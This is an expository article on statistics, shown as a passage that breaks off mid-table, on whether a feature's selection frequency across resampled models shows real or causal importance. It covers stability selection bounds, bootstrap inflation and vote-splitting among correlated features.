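# Does a feature's recurrence across models show that it matters?

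## What recurrence counts measure and what "important" can mean

A machine-learning model predicts an outcome from measured quantities called features, such as blood test results, gene activity levels, pixels or answers on a form. Researchers who build such models often care less about the prediction than about which features it depends on. A single model is unreliable evidence of this, because a slightly different dataset can produce a model that relies on different features. Analysts therefore usually fit the model many times, changing something each time, and trust the features that keep recurring.

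Suppose an analyst draws 100 random samples from one dataset, fits a model to each, and finds that 90 of the models use a certain feature. The analyst then reports that the feature drives the outcome. The count measures how often the fitting procedure used the feature on samples from that dataset. Concluding from it that the feature drives the outcome in the world requires assumptions that analysts rarely state in such reports.

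*A nomogram for predicting the risk of persistent coronary artery aneurysms* (Shang, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied 135 children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, who had developed bulges in a coronary artery. The aim was to predict which bulges would still be there after three months. Over 1,000 resamples, the method selected one blood measurement, total bile acid, 900 times. The paper proposed that disturbed bile acid signalling might hinder arterial repair, and suggested research into altering bile acid metabolism to improve outcomes. It called this mechanism a hypothesis, which may be right, but the 900 selections are direct evidence only that the method consistently selects total bile acid when these data are resampled.

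### Counting selections

Let B be the number of fits and S_b the set of features that fit b selects. The selection frequency of feature j is

π_j = (1/B) · Σ_b 1[j ∈ S_b],

where 1[…] equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. The analyst keeps every feature whose frequency reaches a threshold τ. Barnard (2026), in *RobustModelMaker*, describes a software package that sets τ to 0.7 by default. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, on breast cancer risk, uses the same value and calls it common practice.

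Each fit also needs a rule for which features count as selected. The most common is the lasso, a regression that minimises prediction error plus a penalty, λ · Σ|β_j|, on the size of its coefficients. The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients are selected. A larger λ leaves fewer selected features.

The count depends heavily on this rule. Barnard's package marks every feature whose importance exceeds the median for that run. That is roughly half the features in every fit, so the average frequency is near 0.5 whether or not any feature is related to the outcome. A rule that keeps the top 20 features will keep 20 even if the data are pure noise. With the lasso, the count depends heavily on the penalty, λ. *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* held the penalty fixed across resamples, and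 at least 15 of its 50 candidate predictors were selected in more than 80 percent of them. Heart rate was selected most often, in 99.5 percent. The paper warns that these frequencies describe how reproducibly the method retains a predictor and do not rank predictors by importance, a caution that many users of the same technique omit.

Recurrence across bootstrap resamples is also hard to interpret because the resamples overlap. Each one draws as many rows as the original dataset has, with replacement, and so contains about 63 percent of the original rows, as Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *RoSHAP*. An accidental correlation in the original data will therefore turn up in many of the resamples, and the feature behind it can recur for that reason alone. Because resampling adds no new observations, *A Low-Cost Portable Machine Vision System for Non-Destructive Density Estimation*, which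 drew 1,000 resamples from each of two flasks of algae, notes that its frequencies describe those two cultures and do not establish stability across independently grown batches.

### What changes from one fit to the next

Drawing different rows is only one way to get a different model, and "90 out of 100" means something different for each way.

Fitting models to different rows of data tests how much the result depends on which cases were sampled. Xiang and colleagues show three models for a cancer gene dataset, each built from a different split into training and test sets. All three classify their test cases perfectly, but their top-ranked genes differ.

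A new seed changes only the random choices in training, not the data. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a benchmark on corals under heat stress, ranked features by saliency, which is how strongly a network's output responds to a tiny change in an input. The ranking depended mainly on the network's random initial weights. The benchmark also selected features by t-test, which uses no random numbers. The t-test therefore returns the same features under every seed, and this recurrence is not evidence that the features matter.

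Hyperparameters are settings the analyst chooses before training, such as the lasso's penalty strength, λ. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, found that strongly and weakly penalised models of the same tumour data rank different genes highest, although their average accuracy differs by only 0.21 percentage points. A gene that recurs reliably at one setting can therefore be missing at another.

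Whether a feature recurs can also depend on the type of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between pairs of models with identical predictions. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a rank correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the disagreement came largely from comparing tree-based models with linear ones. A feature that recurs in 100 boosted-tree models might therefore not rank as important in a logistic regression.

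Some researchers try to collect all the good models instead of sampling them. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues define the Rashomon set as every model in a given class whose loss on the data is within some small ε of the lowest achievable loss. An analyst can also count how often each feature appears across this set, which *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) calls support frequency. In that paper's simulation, the high-frequency features closely matched the true ones, except that feature 599 appeared in place of its correlated neighbour, feature 600. But the Rashomon set changes with the data. Donnelly and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap resamples from a dataset of 124 observations and found Rashomon sets ranging from ten models to over ten thousand. In one resample some good models did not use a particular variable, while in another every good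 model relied on it.

### Four readings of one number

The safest reading of a 90 percent frequency concerns the procedure. Given this dataset and this rule, another resample would lead to the same selection about nine times in ten. The count estimates exactly that, and needs no assumption about the outcome. (How far it also limits the number of false selections is a matter for theory, and depends on conditions.)

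On a stronger reading, an important feature carries information about the outcome that the other features lack. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes this reading and its alternatives precise by defining when a feature is irrelevant. Under this reading, feature X_j is irrelevant if the outcome Y is independent of it once all other features are known. This is different from having no association with Y, as the Kawasaki data show. White blood cell count differed sharply between the two groups of children (p < 0.001), yet the lasso selected it in only 505 of 1,000 resamples. Total bile acid was selected 900 times, although it showed a weaker difference when taken alone (p = 0.056). Age in months differed clearly between the groups but was selected 148 times, because the lasso nearly always selected a yes-or-no variable for being under twelve months old instead.

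*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case in the other direction. Y is 1 if two independent coin flips differ and 0 if they match. Neither flip alone is associated with Y, but the two together determine it.

Importance to the model, by contrast, concerns how the fitted function's output or error changes when a feature changes. The most popular score of this kind is SHAP, which treats the features as players in a cooperative game and the prediction as the payoff. For each feature, it averages how much the prediction shifts when that feature is added to each possible group of the other features. Ewald and colleagues point out that SHAP values depend only on the prediction function, not on the true outcome, so they can be computed even for a model that predicts badly.

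Removal-based importance does use the true outcome, because it measures how much the model's error grows when the analyst removes a feature. The analyst can shuffle the feature's values, average the prediction over the values it might have had, or refit the model without it. These methods can disagree, and *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for computing the scores, warns that they measure predictive reliance under one particular removal scheme, not statistical dependence in general.

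Ewald and colleagues show that a model can rely heavily on a feature that holds no information about the outcome. In their example, two features are exact copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome, and the model predicts the first minus the second, which is always zero. Shuffling the first feature breaks this cancellation and raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3.

Barnard adds that selection determines what goes into the final model, whereas SHAP and shuffling describe a model that is already built, so neither kind of method should substitute for the other.

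"Important" can also mean what "driver" suggests, that changing the feature in reality would change the outcome. In the notation of causal inference, the distribution of Y under an intervention, P(Y | do(X_j = x)), differs for at least two values of x. Raskutti and colleagues prove that plain association and causation coincide when the feature's value is assigned at random. Most of the datasets behind selection counts lack this randomisation, and repetition does not make up for its absence. Raskutti and colleagues write that a conclusion about importance may be "stable but consistently target the wrong notion of relevance".

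### A cause that loses to its own effect

A small example with three variables shows how these readings differ. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses a version of it, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) traces it to Wright in 1921. Let X be a standard normal variable. Let Y equal X plus noise of variance 1, and let S equal Y plus noise of variance 0.01. X causes Y, and Y causes S. For example, X could be an exposure, Y a disease, and S a very accurate blood marker of the disease.

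The best linear predictor of Y from X and S weights each by its precision, the inverse of its noise variance. X indicates Y with noise of variance 1, so its precision is 1. S indicates Y with noise of variance 0.01, so its precision is 100. The predictor is therefore (1·X + 100·S)/101, or about 0.01·X + 0.99·S, which puts nearly all the weight on S, the effect.

| Question | Effect S | Cause X |
|---|---|---|
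| Does the lasso select it, with a moderate penalty and a large sample? | In nearly every resample | In almost none |
| How much does the error grow if the analyst refits without it? | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| How much does the error grow if the analyst shuffles its values? | 3.94 | 0.0002 |
| How much does Y change if someone raises it by one unit? | 0 | 1 |

The errors are mean squared errors, and the full predictor starts at about 0.0099. SHAP gives the same order as the other scores. For a linear model, Thackshanaramana notes, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from its mean, so the average size of the SHAP values is about 140 times larger for S than for X. Only the last row reverses the ranking, and it comes from knowing how the variables arose, not from a calculation on the observed data alone.

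X holds a little information about Y that S lacks, so a strict test of conditional independence with enough data would keep it. The lasso drops X because the gain is too small to offset the penalty. In an unlimited sample with standardised features, X drops out once λ exceeds about 1.2 percent of the smallest value that removes every feature. An analyst who tunes λ purely for prediction may choose a value below that level, and then both features recur, X with a coefficient near 0.01. Cause and effect would then have equal recurrence counts, which is hardly better than dropping X.

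More resamples do not help, because they all come from data in which S is almost a copy of Y. More rows only strengthen the tendency to select S. Favoring S is correct for forecasting Y, provided that S is available when the forecast is due and the blood test stays as accurate. If the noise in S differs at another hospital, the best weights change, but a regression on X alone still has a coefficient of 1.

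### Who relies on recurrence

Biomarker research uses recurrence counts more than any other field. A laboratory may have thousands of candidate genes or proteins, a few hundred patients, and the resources to follow up only a handful of candidates. Barnard's own application is typical. It covered 42 measurements on 1,069 blood samples, 118 of them from ovarian cancer cases, and used 100 resamples and a threshold of 0.6. The procedure kept 16 measurements, including three versions of the established marker CA-125. *Interpretable machine learning to predict functional visual outcomes* also ran 100 resamples, on patients with a blocked retinal vein, and cited frequencies between 69 and 100 percent in support of the five features it had chosen. *Select-then-Knock* (2026) nominates biomarkers by their recurrence across repeated splits of the data.

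This is a sensible way to use a count when choosing what to test next, but a paper's conclusions can claim more than the count supports. *Integrative identification of key genes governing Verticillium wilt resistance in Gossypium hirsutum* (Lei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies three algorithms to 50 bootstrap resamples of gene activity in cotton plants and records each algorithm's top 20 genes. Its conclusion names several of the recurring genes as "primary regulators" of resistance to a fungal disease. But the researchers measured activity at intervals over the 48 hours after infecting the plants, so a gene may stand out because it responds to the infection, like S in the example. All the plants also came from one susceptible variety, so there were no resistant plants for comparison. And one of the named genes, *GhCIPK6*, made the top 20 in only one of 50 lasso fits, one of 50 random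 forest fits and 28 of 50 support vector machine fits. The paper does call for functional tests of the genes, and those tests would be needed to support the causal claim.

SHAP users also rely on recurrence, though less obviously. Xiang and colleagues describe studies that refit a model on many resamples or folds, then summarise each feature's SHAP values by their average, by how often the feature ranks highly, or by how much its rank varies. The average still describes how important a feature is to the models, no matter how many models are included.

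Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use tools such as sparse autoencoders to extract features, which are directions in a network's internal activity. To measure recurrence, they check whether a direction from one training run has a close match in another. Because these features are not named columns measured in advance, researchers must first decide how similar two directions have to be to count as the same feature.

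## What theory guarantees about frequently selected features

### How much a resampled count adds to a single test

The simplest selection rule tests each feature on its own. Let z be a feature's test statistic on the full dataset, meaning its estimated effect divided by the standard error of that estimate. A 5 percent test selects the feature when |z| > 1.96. On a bootstrap resample the same calculation gives a new value, z*, which in a large sample varies around z almost like a normal variable with variance 1. The chance that a resample selects the feature is therefore about

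Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. As the number of resamples grows, the selection frequency settles at this value. If the analyst instead draws half of the rows without replacement, the formula is the same with 1.96 · √2, or about 2.77, in place of 1.96.

| z on the full data | Two-sided p-value | Expected frequency, bootstrap | Expected frequency, half-samples |
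|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 17% | 4% |
| 1.96 | 0.05 | 50% | 21% |
| 2.5 | 0.012 | 71% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.003 | 85% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.00006 | 98% | 89% |

The formula depends on the data only through z, so for this rule the count gives the same information as the original test result. A bootstrap frequency of 70 percent corresponds to a p-value of 0.013, and one of 90 percent to a p-value of 0.0012. Among 1,000 null features, about 13 will reach 70 percent and about one will reach 90 percent, however many resamples the analyst draws. Extra resamples make the count more precise but do not change z. When the expected frequency is 85 percent, the standard error is 3.6 points with 100 resamples and 0.36 points with 10,000.

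Bootstrap counts are also too high for null features. A 5 percent test selects a null feature in about 17 percent of resamples on average, because z varies from dataset to dataset with variance 1 and resampling adds another 1. The resampled statistic z* therefore has variance 2 and passes the cut-off with probability 2Φ(−1.96/√2) ≈ 0.166. *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2016) discusses the general problem that tests on bootstrap samples reject true null hypotheses too often.

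The inflation is worse for features with many categories. To explain why forests grown on bootstrap samples select such features more often, *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* ran chi-square tests on 1,000 simulated datasets with categorical features unrelated to the outcome. A chi-square statistic is a sum of squared normal variables, and bootstrap resampling doubles the variance of each one. With a yes-or-no outcome and a large sample, a null feature passes a 5 percent test in 17 percent of resamples on average if it has two categories, about 49 percent if it has ten, and about 72 percent if it has twenty. A selection frequency of 70 percent may therefore reflect only the number of categories. The bias disappeared when the forests used unbiased trees and drew their subsamples without replacement. This is consistent with the calculation, in which drawing half the sample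 without replacement brings the average for a null feature back to exactly 5 percent.

Biostatisticians have used such counts, called bootstrap inclusion frequencies, since the mid-1980s. According to *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, the reasoning is that a variable with a stronger effect should be selected in nearly every replication, while others may be selected by chance. The analyst still has to choose a threshold, and correlated variables can split the selections between them. De Bin, Janitza and colleagues (2014) compared the bootstrap with subsampling in *Subsampling versus bootstrapping in resampling-based model selection for multivariable regression* because of reported problems with the bootstrap.

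Selection counts can add more information when features compete for a place in the model, as they do in the lasso. A single z then no longer describes a feature, and the frequency shows how often the feature is still selected when the data change slightly. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) found that repeated subsampling identified at least as many correct features as a single fit, and often many more, across simulated and real sets of features. The two did about equally well on a design with 1,000 independent features, where Meinshausen and Bühlmann had expected no gain because the problem nearly separates into 1,000 individual decisions.

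### A bound on the expected number of false selections

Stability selection, the procedure that Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed, draws random half-samples of the data without replacement. It runs a selection method on each over a range of penalties, and it keeps every feature whose selection frequency reaches a threshold τ at some penalty in the range. Let p be the number of features, and let q be the average number that one half-sample selects anywhere in the range. If V is the number of null features that the procedure keeps, then under two assumptions

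E(V) ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1) p), for τ above 0.5.

One assumption is that the selection method does no worse than random guessing, meaning that the ratio of true to null features is at least as high among its selections as in the whole set. The other is that null features are exchangeable. Swapping the labels of any null features must leave the joint distribution of their selections unchanged, so every null feature must have the same chance of selection.

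The proof is short.

1. Take one null feature and one half-sample. A method no worse than guessing gives the null features, as a group, at most their proportional share of the q selections. Exchangeability spreads that share evenly, so the half-sample selects this feature with probability at most q/p.
2. Split the data into two disjoint halves. They share no rows, so their selections are independent, and both halves select the feature with probability at most (q/p)².
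3. A feature with frequency τ must appear in both halves of at least a share 2τ − 1 of all splits. At τ = 0.9 it is missing from 10 percent of first halves and 10 percent of second halves, so both contain it in at least 80 percent of splits.
4. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average at most (q/p)² reaches 2τ − 1 with probability at most (q/p)²/(2τ − 1).
5. There are at most p null features, and adding up their probabilities gives the bound.

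The protection comes from the squaring in step 2. A feature with a 2 percent chance of being selected by accident has a 0.04 percent chance of being selected by accident twice, if the two selections are independent. They are independent only on average over the datasets the analyst might have collected. Within a single dataset, an accidental correlation can appear in both halves of many splits. The bound allows for this, but it limits only the average over datasets and doesn't guarantee anything about the analyst's own dataset.

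With 1,000 features, 20 selections per half-sample and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 400/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5, so the procedure keeps at most 0.5 false features on average. This is reassuring if it keeps ten features, but much less so if it keeps one.

With ten features, five selections per half-sample and the same threshold, the bound is 25/(0.8 × 10), or about 3.1. Three false features out of ten would ruin most analyses, so the bound is nearly useless here. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would raise it to 12.5, more than the number of features. Lists this short occur in practice. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fits interpretable models to DNA and RNA sequences, reduces each model to its ten most important features and then checks the stability of its findings by random subsampling.

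The same arithmetic gives weak bounds under the selection rules that analysts actually use. Barnard's package marks roughly half of the features in every fit, so q is about p/2. At its default threshold of 0.7, the bound would be 0.625p, which allows five-eighths of all features to be false selections. For the ovarian cancer application, with 42 measurements and a threshold of 0.6, the bound would be 52.5, more than the number of measurements. In the appendicitis study, at least 15 of 50 predictors had frequencies above 80 percent, so each fit must have selected at least 12 on average, and the bound at τ = 0.8 could be no lower than 4.8. Even if every fit had used a half-sample, this theorem would offer those frequencies little or no support, though this does not show that the features are false.

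The theorem does not cover bootstrap counts because, as Melikechi and Miller (2024) stress in *Integrated path stability selection*, the theory requires subsamples of half the data. The guarantee therefore does not apply to a study such as the cotton one, which counted selections across 50 bootstrap resamples, even if its counts look similar.

Analysts who want the guarantee usually choose a limit on the expected number of false selections, then work out how many features each half-sample may select. At τ = 0.9, allowing each half-sample at most √(0.8p) selections, or about 28 for 1,000 features, keeps the expected number of false ones at or below 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommended thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 and reported that the choice makes little difference. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), which applies the method to boosting, repeats this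 advice and adds that a stable feature should at least appear in more than half of the fits. Melikechi and Miller dispute that the choice makes little difference, citing several studies in which the results changed noticeably with τ even within the recommended range.

### When the null features are not alike

Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability is "perhaps stronger than one would wish". It holds when the null features are independent of each other and of everything else, and in some other symmetrical arrangements. Real data rarely meet these conditions. In their simulations on two real sets of features, the number of false selections still stayed close to the intended level. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the same would happen with other data.

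One of their examples shows how far off the formula can be when exchangeability fails. There are 200 features, and the outcome is the sum of the first two plus noise. The third feature has no effect of its own but has correlation ρ with each of the first two. When ρ is above 0.5, the third feature is more strongly correlated with the outcome than either true feature is, and the lasso wrongly includes it along with them. Suppose that every half-sample selects just these three features. Then q is 3, and at τ = 0.9 the formula gives 9/160, or about 0.06 expected false selections. The true number is 1. The method still does far better than random guessing, so exchangeability is the only assumption that fails. The third feature has a selection probability near 1, while the other 197 null features have probabilities near 0.

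Changing the fits, rather than only repeating them, can fix this. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso multiplies each feature's penalty by a random factor in every fit. The third feature enters the model because it stands in for the first two, and an unfavourable penalty often removes that advantage. In their example, the two true features still appear with probability close to 1, and the third appears much less often.

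They also prove that, in a linear model with Gaussian noise, the randomised lasso with a sufficiently high threshold keeps every feature whose coefficient is large enough and no null features, with a probability that approaches 1 as the problem grows. The theorem requires a limit on how nearly redundant small groups of features can be, but this condition is typically much weaker than the one under which an ordinary lasso succeeds. The theorem shows that a suitable threshold exists but doesn't give its value, so it helps explain why the method can work but gives an analyst little help in choosing the threshold.

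Data on vitamin B2 production in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* show the improvement. The researchers shuffled the values of all but six of 4,088 genes across samples, so that the shuffled genes had no real relation to the outcome. A lasso tuned by cross-validation still selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six intact genes ahead of all the shuffled ones, and the randomised version ranked all six ahead.

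### Complementary pairs

*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth 2018, first appeared in 2013) removed both assumptions. Its method draws random half-samples in complementary pairs, meaning that the two halves don't overlap. The proof therefore holds for any number of pairs, even one, whereas the original theorem applies to the average over every possible half-sample.

The larger change is that the bound now depends on p_k, the probability that the selection method picks feature k when it runs on a fresh dataset of half the size. Steps 2 to 4 of the earlier proof need only this probability to show that the procedure keeps feature k with probability at most p_k²/(2τ − 1). At τ = 0.9, a feature with p_k = 0.05 is kept with probability at most 0.3 percent. The limit is 5 percent at p_k = 0.2 and 31 percent at p_k = 0.5, and the bound gives no limit once p_k reaches about 0.9.

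Now choose a cut-off θ and call a feature low-probability if its p_k is at most θ. Adding up over these features gives

E(low-probability features kept) ≤ θ/(2τ − 1) · E(low-probability features that one half-sample selects).

Shah and Samworth suggest θ = q/p, the average selection probability. With 1,000 features, 50 selections per half-sample and a threshold of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so the procedure keeps, on average, at most a quarter as many low-probability features as a single half-sample selects.

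This holds for any selection method and any data with independent, identically distributed rows. But a null feature can have a high selection probability. In the 200-feature example, the misleading third feature has a p_k close to 1, so the theorem doesn't limit how often the procedure keeps it. A feature that isn't null can also have a low selection probability. In the earlier example of a cause X and a blood marker S, a lasso with a moderate penalty rarely selects the cause, so the theorem guarantees that stability selection will nearly always leave it out.

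Shah and Samworth argue that a procedure built on top of a selection method can only be expected to keep the features that method tends to select, and that defining signal and noise precisely does not help in understanding the procedure. The theorem leaves open whether those features matter.

They also prove a bound on how many high-probability features the procedure misses. This bound applies only to thresholds below 0.5, while the bound on low-probability features needs a threshold above 0.5, so no threshold provides both guarantees. For an analyst who uses 0.7, the theorem limits how many low-probability features are selected but not how many high-probability features are missed.

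Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, extended these results from two halves to any number of disjoint subsamples. Using more subsamples gives more independent selections, but each is based on less data and is less reliable. The paper still defines an uninformative feature as one that the method rarely selects, and states that the user has to trust the method to select relevant features more often than irrelevant ones.

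### Tighter bounds and what they assume

The original bound is usually far too high. Suppose that 1,000 features are independent of each other and of the outcome, and that a lasso selects 20 of them from each half-sample. Because the features are independent, the lasso selects roughly those with |z*| > 2.33 in the half-sample. A feature then reaches a selection frequency of 0.9 over many half-samples only if its full-data |z| exceeds about 4.57. The expected number of such features is about 0.005, a hundredth of the bound of 0.5.

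Most of the looseness in the bound comes from Markov's inequality in step 4, which is exact only if the share of splits in which both halves select the feature is always either 0 or 2τ − 1. In Shah and Samworth's simulations, this share followed a smoother distribution, with a peak near zero and a thin tail. Assuming that the distribution has a single peak lowers the bound in this example from 0.5 to about 0.17 with 50 pairs. A stronger assumption about the shape of the tail, called r-concavity, lowers it further, but that bound requires numerical computation.

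This pessimism causes stability selection to miss true features. In simulations with 20 true features among 1,000, Melikechi and Miller found that it usually selected no false features but also few true ones. The lasso tuned by cross-validation selected about 14 true features, along with more than 50 false ones.

Integrated path stability selection uses the same half-samples as ordinary stability selection, which scores a feature by its highest selection frequency over the range of penalties. The integrated version instead averages a function of the feature's frequency at each penalty. In its cubic form, the function is (2x − 1)³ for a frequency x of at least 0.5, and zero below that. At a given penalty, the function equals 0.008 for a feature that appears in 60 percent of half-samples and 0.512 for one that appears in 90 percent.

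With B pairs of half-samples and a cut-off t on the score, the expected number of false selections is at most 1/t times the average, over the range of penalties, of

q²/(B²p) + 3(B − 1)q⁴/(B²p³) + (B − 1)(B − 2)q⁶/(B²p⁵).

Here q is the average number of features selected at one penalty. Because q is usually much smaller than p, each term is tiny compared with q²/p. With a single penalty and 50 pairs, the bound in the example with 1,000 features and 20 selections is about 0.0003 for features kept at a frequency of 0.9.

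That is lower than the true value of 0.005, which cannot happen if the theorem's assumption holds. The assumption, which Melikechi and Miller call Condition 1, is that a null feature has at most a (q/p)^(2m) chance of being selected by both halves of each of m different splits. For one split, this follows from the older assumptions. The cubic bound also needs the condition to hold for two and three splits, which is close to assuming that each split came from new data.

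The splits all come from the same data. Let s be the share of splits of a given dataset in which both halves select the feature. The chance that both halves select it in each of two random splits is the average of s² over datasets. Because a dataset with an accidentally large z has a large s, s varies across datasets, and this average is therefore larger than the square of the average of s. In the example, every feature's selection probability is exactly q/p, which allows no such variation, so the condition fails.

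The failure matters less at commonly used settings. If the cut-off is set to allow one expected false selection, the same example yields about 0.8, which is within the target. Melikechi and Miller studied the condition empirically for one, two and three splits. In nearly all of their simulations, the average number of false selections was closer to the target than with the older methods. The integrated method is therefore well calibrated and has good empirical support, but its guarantee requires a stronger assumption than the older bounds do and is doubtful at very small error targets.

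The choice of bound strongly affected how many genes were selected from a standard dataset of 62 colon tissue samples and 1,908 genes. Melikechi and Miller compared five methods, allowing each at most 0.5 expected false selections. All five used selection frequencies from half-samples of the same data. The original bound selected one gene, the single-peak version two, and the r-concave version seven. The integrated method selected 11 genes with a quadratic function and 16 with the cubic one. A gene's absence from such a list may therefore reflect the bound used to set the threshold more than anything about the gene.

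*Nonparametric IPSS* (Melikechi, Dunson and Miller, 2024) extended the method to any feature importance score by replacing the penalty with a cut-off on the score. It applied the method to gradient boosting and random forests and named SHAP values as a possible next step. Each feature receives an expected-false-positive score, which is the smallest error target at which the procedure would keep it. If the j features with the lowest such scores all score at most t, then t/j is an approximate upper bound on the share of them that are false. The theorem and Condition 1 carry over unchanged. The theorem limits false selections only if null features have a low enough chance of ranking highly on the importance score. A score that favours features with many categories would not meet this requirement.

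### Repeating a procedure on one fixed dataset

The bounds so far average over datasets. Nir and Keinan's *Select-then-Knock* instead holds the dataset fixed and studies how repetition affects the errors already in it. Their procedure randomly splits the rows, screens the features on one part and tests those that pass on the other. It does this 25 times and keeps the features selected at least 13 times.

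Let u be the probability that one repetition selects a given feature from this dataset. If the random choices in different repetitions are independent, the number of selections in 25 repetitions follows a binomial distribution with success probability u, even though the repetitions share rows. The chance of keeping the feature is the probability that at least 13 of the 25 repetitions select it.

| Chance of selection in one repetition | Chance that the majority rule keeps the feature |
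|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04% |
| 0.4 | 15.4% |
| 0.6 | 84.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

The majority rule pushes selection probabilities below one half towards zero and those above one half towards one. If 1,000 null features each have a 20 percent chance of being selected per repetition, a single repetition selects about 200 of them, while the majority rule keeps 0.4 on average. But a null feature with an 80 percent chance is almost certain to be kept. The same effect applies to true features, so the rule discards a weak one with a 40 percent chance per repetition about 85 percent of the time.

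Nir and Keinan show that the expected number of false selections after aggregation is at most the expected number in one repetition times a multiplier, which depends on the highest selection probability of any null feature. The multiplier is about 0.002 if that probability is 0.2, 0.38 if it is 0.4, and 1.41 if it is 0.6. For this rule, the bound guarantees a reduction in false selections only when the probability is below 0.5. But the analyst can't determine the highest null probability from the selection counts without already knowing which features are null.

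More repetitions make the selection more precise but don't correct its errors. As the number of repetitions grows, the kept set converges to the features whose selection probability is at least one half. With 1,000 features whose probabilities all differ from one half by at least 0.1, about 500 repetitions are enough to recover that set with 95 percent probability. Nir and Keinan describe this set as a property of the algorithm on one dataset, which need not match the set of true features.

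They also prove bounds that do not assume independence. These relate the average overlap between the selected sets to the number of features that survive the majority rule. For instance, at least one feature must survive when repetitions agree more often than the threshold requires. Since the bounds use only the recorded selections, they apply equally to a group of true features and a group of false ones.

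Controlling the false discovery rate in every run does not guarantee control after voting. In one counterexample, there is one null feature and there are 25 true ones, and each of 25 repetitions selects the null feature together with one true feature chosen at random. Half of the selections in each repetition are false, so the false discovery proportion is 0.5. The null feature appears in all 25 repetitions, while each true feature appears in about one, so the majority rule keeps the null feature and, except with negligible probability, nothing else. This raises the false discovery proportion from 0.5 to 1, and as repetitions accumulate it tends to 1 with certainty.

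The example also shows that a selector can be worse than random guessing, a possibility that Meinshausen and Bühlmann assumed away and considered harmless to exclude. If the runs were half-sample fits, their formula at a threshold of 0.9 would give 4/(0.8 × 26), or about 0.19 expected false selections, but the actual value is 1. Their exchangeability assumption holds because there is only one null feature. A random guess of two features out of 26 would include the null feature in only 8 percent of runs. This selector includes it in every run, so it is worse than random guessing even though half of the features it selects are true.

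Nir and Keinan built the selector to make a logical point and do not suggest that their own procedure behaves this way. They state that their procedure's final list has no proven limit on the number or proportion of false selections. Even if the expected number of false selections in each repetition were limited, the resulting limit for the final list would be 25/13 times as large, or nearly double.

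### What counts as a null feature

The theorems all limit unwanted selections, but they define "unwanted" in different ways.

| Result | Features that the bound counts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Meinshausen and Bühlmann | Those with a zero coefficient in the true model | Null features are exchangeable, and the method is no worse than guessing |
| Shah and Samworth, basic bound | Those that a half-sample rarely selects | None beyond independent, identically distributed rows |
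| Beinrucker and colleagues | Those that a smaller subsample rarely selects | None beyond independent, identically distributed rows |
| Melikechi and Miller | Those outside an unspecified set of true features | Null features rarely recur in both halves of several splits |
| *Select-then-Knock* | Those in any null set that the analyst specifies | Repetitions are independent once the dataset is fixed |

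Only the zero-coefficient definition describes a specific relation between a feature and the outcome, and that relation depends on which other features are in the model. In an example from Nir and Keinan, the outcome is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is correlated with X₁. With both in the model, X₂ has a zero coefficient and is null. If a screening step drops X₁, or if nobody measured it, X₂ predicts the outcome and is no longer null. A procedure can then select X₂ in every run without making an error by the theorem's standard.

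The definitions don't mention causes, and the proofs couldn't use them. The bounds depend on how a selection method behaves on rows drawn from some joint distribution of features and outcome, and different causal arrangements can produce the same distribution. In the earlier example, X causes Y and Y causes S. The same joint distribution results from drawing S first, then Y as 0.995 · S plus noise of variance 0.00995, and then X as half of Y plus noise of variance 0.5. Every half-sample is equally likely under both arrangements, so the selection frequencies and error bounds are the same. But raising S by one unit raises Y by 0.995 in the reversed arrangement and doesn't change Y in the original.

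## How correlated features distort selection counts

A feature's selection frequency also depends on which other features the analyst measured. If two features carry almost the same information, a method that needs only one of them will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other, so it may not pick either one often.

### Vote-splitting between near-copies

Statisticians call this vote-splitting. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, gave what they believe is the first proof that it happens with the lasso. In their model, the outcome is

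Y = β·Z + X₃ + noise,

where Z and X₃ are independent with variance 1, and β is slightly above 1. Nobody measures Z. The analyst has X₃ and two proxies for Z, called X₁ and X₂, each equal to Z plus a little noise of its own.

As the analyst lowers the lasso's penalty from a very high value, features enter the model one at a time. One of the proxies enters first, because the proxies have the strongest correlation with Y. If it is X₁, X₃ enters next, because X₁ already explains nearly everything that X₂ could. Faletto and Bien prove that the probability of the order "X₁, then X₃" approaches one half as the sample grows. By symmetry, so does the probability of "X₂, then X₃". If the analyst keeps the first two features to enter in every half-sample, the expected frequency of X₃ tends to 100 percent and that of each proxy to 50 percent.

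This ranks the features in the wrong order for prediction. A proxy with noise variance v predicts better on its own than a lone feature with coefficient b whenever β²/b² > 1 + v, and both proxies in this model meet that condition.

Now suppose the lone feature is weaker and enters only 80 percent of the fits, and the analyst keeps every feature selected in at least 70 percent of them.

| Feature | Selection frequency | Kept at a 70% threshold? |
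|---|---|---|
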